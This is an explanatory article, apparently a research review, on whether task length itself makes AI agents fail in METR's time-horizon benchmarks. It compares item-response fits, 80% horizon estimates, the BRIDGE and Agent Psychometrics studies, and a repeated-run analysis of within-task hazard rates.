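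METR prefers tasks that current models fail, which could produce this pattern by making its short tasks unusually hard. Errors in the human times could produce it too, as could the minutes contractors spend getting familiar with a task. Nguyen and Fithian also required difficulty to stay level or rise with length, so their fitted curve would look flat even if thirty-minute tasks were slightly easier for AI than two-minute ones.

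### Does the curve predict better than a straight line?

Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve on tasks it hadn't been fitted to. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models to four of the groups and predicted success on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They scored the predictions with four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks. The main model did better than a straight line on all twelve combinations, as did a simpler model with a curve but no family effects. However, the twelve comparisons use the same predictions, so they aren't twelve separate confirmations.

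Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period of GPT-4. For some of these AIs, letting difficulty depart from human time moved horizons outside METR's confidence intervals, which METR had guessed was unlikely in its note on modelling assumptions. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the curves nearly coincide, so the flat region matters little for the horizons of current agents. It matters more to anyone using METR's tasks to study why agents fail, because length hardly affects difficulty across a large range of the task lengths in the suite.

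How difficulty changes with human time is unknown for tasks longer than a day or so. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could level off again or rise steeply, and that a straight-line model wouldn't show either.

### When length explains half the variance

Nguyen and Fithian compare their curve with a reference line to judge how well length predicts difficulty. They measure both difficulty and the logarithm of human time in standard deviations, so the slope of a straight-line fit equals the correlation between the two, and the square of that correlation is the share of the variance in difficulty that length explains. The reference line has a slope of 1/√2, or about 0.71, at which length would explain half the variance, as in the four-task example. A steeper line would mean that length explains more than half.

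By this standard, they judge that length predicts difficulty well across the whole suite. For tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the curve is much flatter than the reference line, though the tasks still differ a lot in difficulty. They suggest that difficulty may be hard to predict in such a range, or that nobody has yet found the right predictor.

The share of variance that length explains also depends on how widely task lengths vary within a suite. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a two-parameter model to METR's tasks and estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. By this estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long, or about 2.2 doublings.

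If the standard deviation of task lengths in METR's suite is four doublings, length explains 4²/(4² + 2.2²), or about three-quarters, of the variance in difficulty. If it were only 1.5 doublings, with most tasks within a factor of eight in length, length would explain about 30%, even though each doubling would have the same effect. Length therefore predicts difficulty well in METR's suite partly because METR included tasks of so many different lengths. Someone choosing between a two-hour job and a four-hour job for an agent would learn much more from the jobs' other properties.

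### Abilities that reproduce METR's horizons

The model also estimates each AI's ability, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities with a straight line, they matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model matched METR's less closely.

A high R² is easy to get when the values span a wide range, but this match is close even allowing for that. If the horizons have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, the typical discrepancy is about 12%.

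Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may in effect measure general ability on the suite. The method assumes a straight line, which is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, but the error in that range has little influence on the estimate of an AI's ability because the estimate depends on results across all the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* made a related point in December 2025, reporting that accuracy on HCAST alone predicts the trend in METR's horizons.

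This supports METR's ranking of AIs and much of its trend, but not the idea that task length is what limits them. A suite could produce the same abilities and horizons if its longer tasks were harder for some reason other than their length.

### Equally long tasks and the 80% horizon

Differences between equally long tasks matter more if someone needs an agent to be reliable. Moss distinguishes two kinds of 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones. At 50% success the two horizons are the same, because unusually hard and unusually easy tasks balance out in Moss's model. At 80% they differ, because an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 points, while a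 hard one can lower it by up to 80.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long, because METR assumed that all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

METR's researchers disagreed, replying that they fit each curve to all the runs on all the tasks, hard and easy, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to say METR calculates the typical horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one, but his own model produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought this was partly because Moss included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. If an estimate is too short, the task looks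 unusually hard for its length, so errors in the estimates inflate the apparent variation in difficulty.

The 4.7-fold variation in difficulty can't by itself produce Moss's 26-fold gap between typical and marginal 80% horizons. METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling already includes the differences between equally long tasks. Removing those differences, as Moss estimates them, would raise the slope to about 1.1. An AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would then have a typical 80% horizon of about 25 minutes and a marginal one of about 12, a twofold gap. The marginal figure fits METR's finding that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% ones. Even with the steepest possible slope, the gap would be less than fourfold. The rest probably arises because Moss's model also lets tasks differ in discrimination. Every AI has roughly even odds on a task with very low discrimination,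 so such tasks make an 80% average hard to reach at any length.

The slope of 1.1 matches the fall in log-odds that a constant hazard produces when a task at the agent's 50% horizon doubles in length. METR's curves are flatter, which could therefore be due to the mix of easy and hard tasks at each length and errors in the human times, even if agents never recovered from mistakes. This doesn't show that they never recover, because the slope comes from comparing different tasks rather than lengthening one.

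### Inferring human time from AI failures

If human time predicts difficulty, difficulty can also be used to estimate human time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) does this to avoid the cost of timing people. It estimates difficulty by fitting a two-parameter model to AI results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, a linear fit between estimated difficulty and the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in time. The paper then uses this fit to estimate human times for the other benchmarks.

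The estimates roughly agree with the available human times. On SWE-bench Verified, they increase across the benchmark's four time ranges. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the first human team's time, but the R² was only 0.45. Together, these figures suggest that the puzzles took people similar times. If so, using the average time for every puzzle would have been within a factor of two for about 80% of them. Liu and colleagues also left out puzzles that no model solved.

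The link between difficulty and time may be weaker in a broader set of tasks. Krsteski and Meyer tried a similar conversion on the tasks in their collection with recorded human times. The rank correlation between predicted and recorded times was 0.42, where 1 would mean the predictions put all the tasks in the right order.

BRIDGE converts every cause of agent failure into extra estimated human time. For MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, Liu and colleagues set three standards of success for each competition. They estimated that submitting a valid entry takes a person from under a minute to several hours, while winning a medal mostly takes 4 to 64 hours. The longer estimate for medals is plausible because winning one does take more work. But the method would also assign extra hours to a booking page with a moving advertisement, which stops an agent but takes a person seconds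 to deal with.

Lenient scoring has the opposite effect. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, most of BRIDGE's time estimates were around 4 to 15 minutes. An AI judge scored the results without an expert's answer to compare them with, and Liu and colleagues counted work with minor mistakes as successful. If the judge's scoring was too lenient, the tasks would look easier than they are and BRIDGE would assign them times that are too short.

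BRIDGE's estimates are best understood as the length of a METR task that is equally hard for AIs. They can help compare benchmarks, but they can't be used to test whether length makes agents fail, because they are derived from those failures. They are also least informative in the region that Nguyen and Fithian found to be flat. If a two-minute task and a thirty-minute task are equally hard for AIs, AI results alone can't show which one a person would finish faster. BRIDGE's estimates for SWE-bench Verified and GDPval are concentrated in this region.

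### Has anyone added messiness to length?

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using messiness to predict this kind of difficulty. It uses AI models to grade the tasks in four coding benchmarks on features such as how easy the result is to verify, how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how complex the fix is. It then uses 15 of these features to predict the task difficulties estimated by a Rasch model.

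Accuracy here is how often a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions based only on each agent's average success rate were 72% accurate. Adding the graded features raised this to 84%, and using the difficulties estimated from the full results raised it to 94.5%. The features therefore gave about half the improvement that the estimated difficulties gave, and about a third on the other three benchmarks.

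Some of these features resemble messiness, but others probably reflect length, since a complex fix takes people longer. Ge and colleagues compared their predictions with a baseline that ignored the task, not with one that used human time, so we can't tell how much either the features or human time would improve predictions based on the other.

They also found that the features predicted difficulty better when graders could see the tests, the reference solution and the code as well as the instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised accuracy from 79% to 84.5%. Perhaps some tasks are hard because the tests check for things the instructions don't mention, which would be a form of messiness. But a reference solution also shows how much code the task requires. Ge and colleagues accept that their results are only predictive, and suggest altering one aspect of a task at a time to find what makes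 it hard.

None of these studies puts messiness ratings and measured human time into the same model of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's model could easily take both:

$$D_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + c\,m_i + u_{F(i)} + e_i$$

where *m* is the task's messiness score and *c* is the difficulty added by each point. If messiness had been making long tasks look hard, the curve *f* would become flatter once the score was included. If messiness mattered but was unrelated to length, *f* would keep its shape and the unexplained differences between tasks would shrink. Unlike METR's two-step regression, this would estimate both effects together. It could also show whether messiness explains why tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ so much in difficulty when length doesn't.

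The number of task families limits how small an effect this analysis could detect. If each of the 79 families counted as only one task, the correlation between messiness and the difficulty that length doesn't explain would have to exceed about 0.22 to be distinguishable from zero. METR's 2025 ratings correlated at about 0.5 with excess success, so an effect of that size should be detectable if it still exists.

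## What repeated runs of the same task show

In 2025 Ord proposed that each AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This is the clearest statement of the view that length itself makes agents fail. If he is right, only the total time matters, so it makes no difference whether we describe a job as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks. An agent that has completed five hours of work is also as likely to fail in the next minute as it was at the start. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and this half-life is its 50% time horizon.

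If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task (a constant hazard), its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. By eye, a constant hazard fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter fewer. It fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

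Hamilton (2026) then fitted curves that let the hazard change and found that it fell as tasks went on, for every AI model and for people. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. If the hazard does fall, an agent that gets through the early part of a long task is increasingly likely to finish it, and each extra hour adds less risk of failure than the one before.

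### Why one curve fits several explanations

METR's curve can't show this directly because its short and long tasks are different tasks. In a November 2026 preprint, Zhao argues that the curve can't separate what happens within a task from differences between tasks.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. An agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and these chances stay the same throughout a task. Overall, the agent succeeds on 63% of 10-minute tasks, 47% of 20-minute tasks, 39% of 30-minute tasks and 34% of 40-minute tasks. Its success rate drops by a quarter between 10 and 20 minutes but by only an eighth between 30 and 40, because by then almost all its successes are on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the overall rates would conclude that the agent's chance of failing in each minute falls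 as a task goes on.

Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows how large the effect can be by simulating tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty. Fitting Hamilton's type of curve to the results gave a shape parameter of 0.53, where 1 means a constant hazard and lower values mean a falling one. The values that persuaded Ord clustered around 0.6. Hamilton had also warned that difficulty and human time are "basically the same thing" in METR's data.

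A rising hazard can hide behind the same curve. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t* is

$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/s)^k}$$

where *Z* is how hard the task is for its length, *s* sets the time scale and *k* describes how the hazard changes. The hazard falls during the task if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. When *k* is 2, for example, the hazard two hours into a task is twice what it was after one hour.

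Zhao's example uses a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.8 in natural logarithms, or 0.55 per doubling of length, close to METR's typical 0.6. A falling hazard (*k* = 0.8), a constant one (*k* = 1) and a rising one (*k* = 2) can all produce exactly this curve, so they couldn't be distinguished even with unlimited data on single runs. The more the hazard rises, the faster success falls with length at a given difficulty. But averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the curve, so a wider mix of difficulties can cancel out the extra steepness.

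Comparing how well the formulas fit doesn't solve the problem either. Hamilton's curve fitted better than METR's for seven AI models and worse for another seven. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a METR-style curve with an exponential one on mathematics problems, and the two ranked the AI models almost identically. The paper treats the fitted horizons as summaries of how success varies with difficulty, not as measurements of a mechanism.

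### What a second run adds

Rerunning the same agent on the same task provides the missing information. The table shows what would happen in Zhao's example on tasks at the agent's 50% horizon.

| Within-task hazard | Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that two runs both succeed | Chance that a second run succeeds if the first failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.8) | 50% | 33.3% | 33% |
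| Constant (*k* = 1) | 50% | 36.5% | 27% |
| Rises (*k* = 2) | 50% | 43.1% | 14% |

Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of its runs at tasks of a given length. If those tasks were all equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed 50% of the time. How often both runs succeed therefore shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty, which shows how steeply success must fall with length at each level of difficulty.

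Comparing two runs of a one-hour task with one run of a two-hour task also shows why this works. If the hazard is constant, the total risk is the same, so the agent should succeed in both one-hour runs as often as in the single two-hour run. In Zhao's example, the success rate on tasks twice as long as the horizon is indeed 36.5%. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first hour of a new run, so two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success. If the hazard falls, they are less likely.

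Zhao expresses the result as 1/*k*, the number of times a task's length must double to lower success as much as requiring the agent to succeed twice. A value of one means the hazard is constant, and a value below one means it rises.

### How often repeated runs agree

METR usually runs an agent several times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of these sets of runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If an agent's chance of success depended only on the task's length and the runs were independent, that figure would be only about 60%.

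Among tasks of the same length, there are many that an agent almost always completes and others that it almost always fails. This is evidence against the simplest form of Ord's proposal, in which each minute a task would take a human adds the same risk of failure, whatever the task. But each task could still have its own constant risk per minute, as Ord's footnote allows.

The 83% figure doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls. In Zhao's example, two runs at the 50% horizon would agree 67% of the time with a falling hazard, 73% with a constant one and 86% with a rising one, all above the 50% expected if all tasks of that length were equally hard. The 83% can't be compared directly with these figures because it covers tasks of all lengths and sets with different numbers of runs.

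*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that success on a single attempt and consistency over repeated attempts diverge as tasks get longer. But in all three versions of Zhao's example, a success also becomes less likely to repeat on longer tasks, so a change in consistency with length isn't enough to tell the versions apart.

### Results from METR's two suites

Zhao applied the method to METR's public data for the original suite and the larger suite from January 2026. In the main analyses, none of the 95% intervals for 1/*k* lay entirely above one, so there was no good evidence that any model's hazard falls within a task. A falling hazard is still possible, because many of the intervals included values above and below one.

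For the strongest models (those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes), many intervals lay entirely below one, which suggests a rising hazard. The table shows how many.

| Runs and tasks included | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with lengths from timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
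| Only tasks with estimated lengths | Too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

The two suites share 155 tasks and some runs, so they aren't independent tests. Zhao also calculated many intervals without correcting for how many there were.

A preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, provides similar evidence, though it uses the same METR data. Averaged across the AI models, the task length at which an agent had a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs was about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon in the original suite and 2.4 times shorter in the newer one. Under a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. Merlet Echavarría presents this as a gap in reliability and doesn't discuss hazards.

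For GPT-5 on the original suite, comparing runs from different batches gave a 1/*k* of 0.30, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.54. With the fitted slope, this implies that if GPT-5 failed a task at its two-hour horizon, a second attempt would succeed only about 12% of the time, compared with 50% if all tasks of that length were equally hard. The cause of the failure is therefore usually still present on the next attempt. It could be an unclear requirement or a skill the model lacks, but it is unlikely to be a random slip.

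### Does the result depend on the human times?

The conclusion for the newer suite depends on how METR obtained the human times. For 29% of its tasks, METR used an expert's estimate instead of recorded times from people. Leaving those tasks out removes the clear evidence of a rising hazard for all ten of the strongest models.

This may be partly because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates themselves also moved closer to one. Across all the models Zhao could analyze, the median 1/*k* was 0.66 with all the tasks (20 models), 0.78 with only the timed ones (20 models) and 0.98 with only the estimated ones (13 models).

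Both groups of tasks gave higher values than the two combined. This could happen if the estimated tasks, which tend to be longer, are also harder for their stated length. Success would then fall more steeply with length in the combined data than in either group, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or a changing mix of tasks could be the cause, but can't say which.

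Random errors in timing people probably didn't create the appearance of a rising hazard, because they flatten the curve of success against length, which pushes 1/*k* up. Systematic errors could create it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which METR's public data can't test. Those tasks would then be recorded as shorter than they would be for an average worker, so difficulty would rise too quickly with recorded length, and an agent's success would fall steeply even if its hazard never changed. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised AI horizons by 28% to 47%, so the way human times are calculated affects more than Zhao's analysis.

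### What the method assumes

The method assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent, apart from sharing the task's difficulty. Runs that METR launched together might also share a problem such as a slow server, which would make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task. This would make 1/*k* too small and suggest a rising hazard that doesn't exist. Comparing runs from different batches, with start times at least an hour apart, removes this problem unless the same fault affected several batches. The result for the original suite still held in this comparison.

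It also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks, in terms of *Z*, is the same at every length. Messiness would break this assumption if longer tasks are messier, as they tend to be in METR's suite. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but tasks that are four times as long have twice the failure rate per minute because they are messier. Their total risk is then eight times as high, with a factor of four from the extra time and a factor of two from the messiness. Zhao's method would give a 1/*k* of 0.67, which would suggest a rising hazard even though no task has one. The median in the newer suite is 0.66, so a moderate association between length and messiness could explain the typical result.

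The error could also go in the other direction. METR favors short tasks that current models fail, which raises the failure rate per minute on short tasks. This would make a failure rate that rises during a task look constant or falling. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Interpreting *k* as something that happens during a task also requires assuming that the start of a long task is like a short task. This is true of the running-total experiments but much less obvious for METR's tasks, since the first hour of an eight-hour research problem may have little in common with a one-hour bug fix. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption because they never include the same task at two lengths.

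Finally, Zhao's estimates assume that METR's curve has the right shape, which is doubtful because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes using an item-response model. Most of the strongest models still showed a rising hazard when Zhao left out tasks shorter than eight minutes, but that excludes only part of the flat region. Zhao also tried a version that doesn't assume a particular shape, but its intervals were too wide to support a conclusion.

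### Two meanings of a rising hazard

Even if the estimates are right, they could be explained in two ways. The hazard may rise during a task, perhaps because errors pile up or the agent loses track of earlier work. Length would then be even more harmful than Ord first proposed, because each extra hour would be riskier than the last. Or the time a task takes a human may be only a loose measure of how hard it is for an agent. If eight-hour tasks are more than eight times as hard for an agent as one-hour tasks, success will fall faster than a constant hazard predicts, even if the hazard doesn't rise during any task.

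The size of the estimates is a reason to doubt that the first explanation is complete. GPT-5's value of 0.30 corresponds to a *k* of about 3.3. If this described a single task, about 90% of the total risk would fall in the second half. That may be true of some tasks, such as those where a final test exposes every earlier mistake. It seems less likely to be true of software work in general, where an agent can also fail early by misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.54, would put almost three-quarters of the risk in the second half.

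Zhao's argument that the hazard can't be determined from one curve is better supported than these estimates. It follows from established results in statistics, and others have made the same point informally. The reanalysis is a recent single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have published a response to it by the end of November 2026. Zhao reports using AI assistants to do much of the mathematics, write the code and draft the text, and personally checking the proofs and results. The code is public, so others can check the results too. The data predate the longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

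Researchers could next use METR's messiness ratings to divide the repeated-run tasks into cleaner and messier groups and estimate 1/*k* within each. If the estimates moved close to one, the apparent rise in the hazard would probably be due to longer tasks being messier. If they stayed well below one, messiness as METR rated it would be a less likely explanation, but either a rising hazard or a loose measure of difficulty could still account for the result. The groups would be small, however, so the intervals might be too wide to tell.
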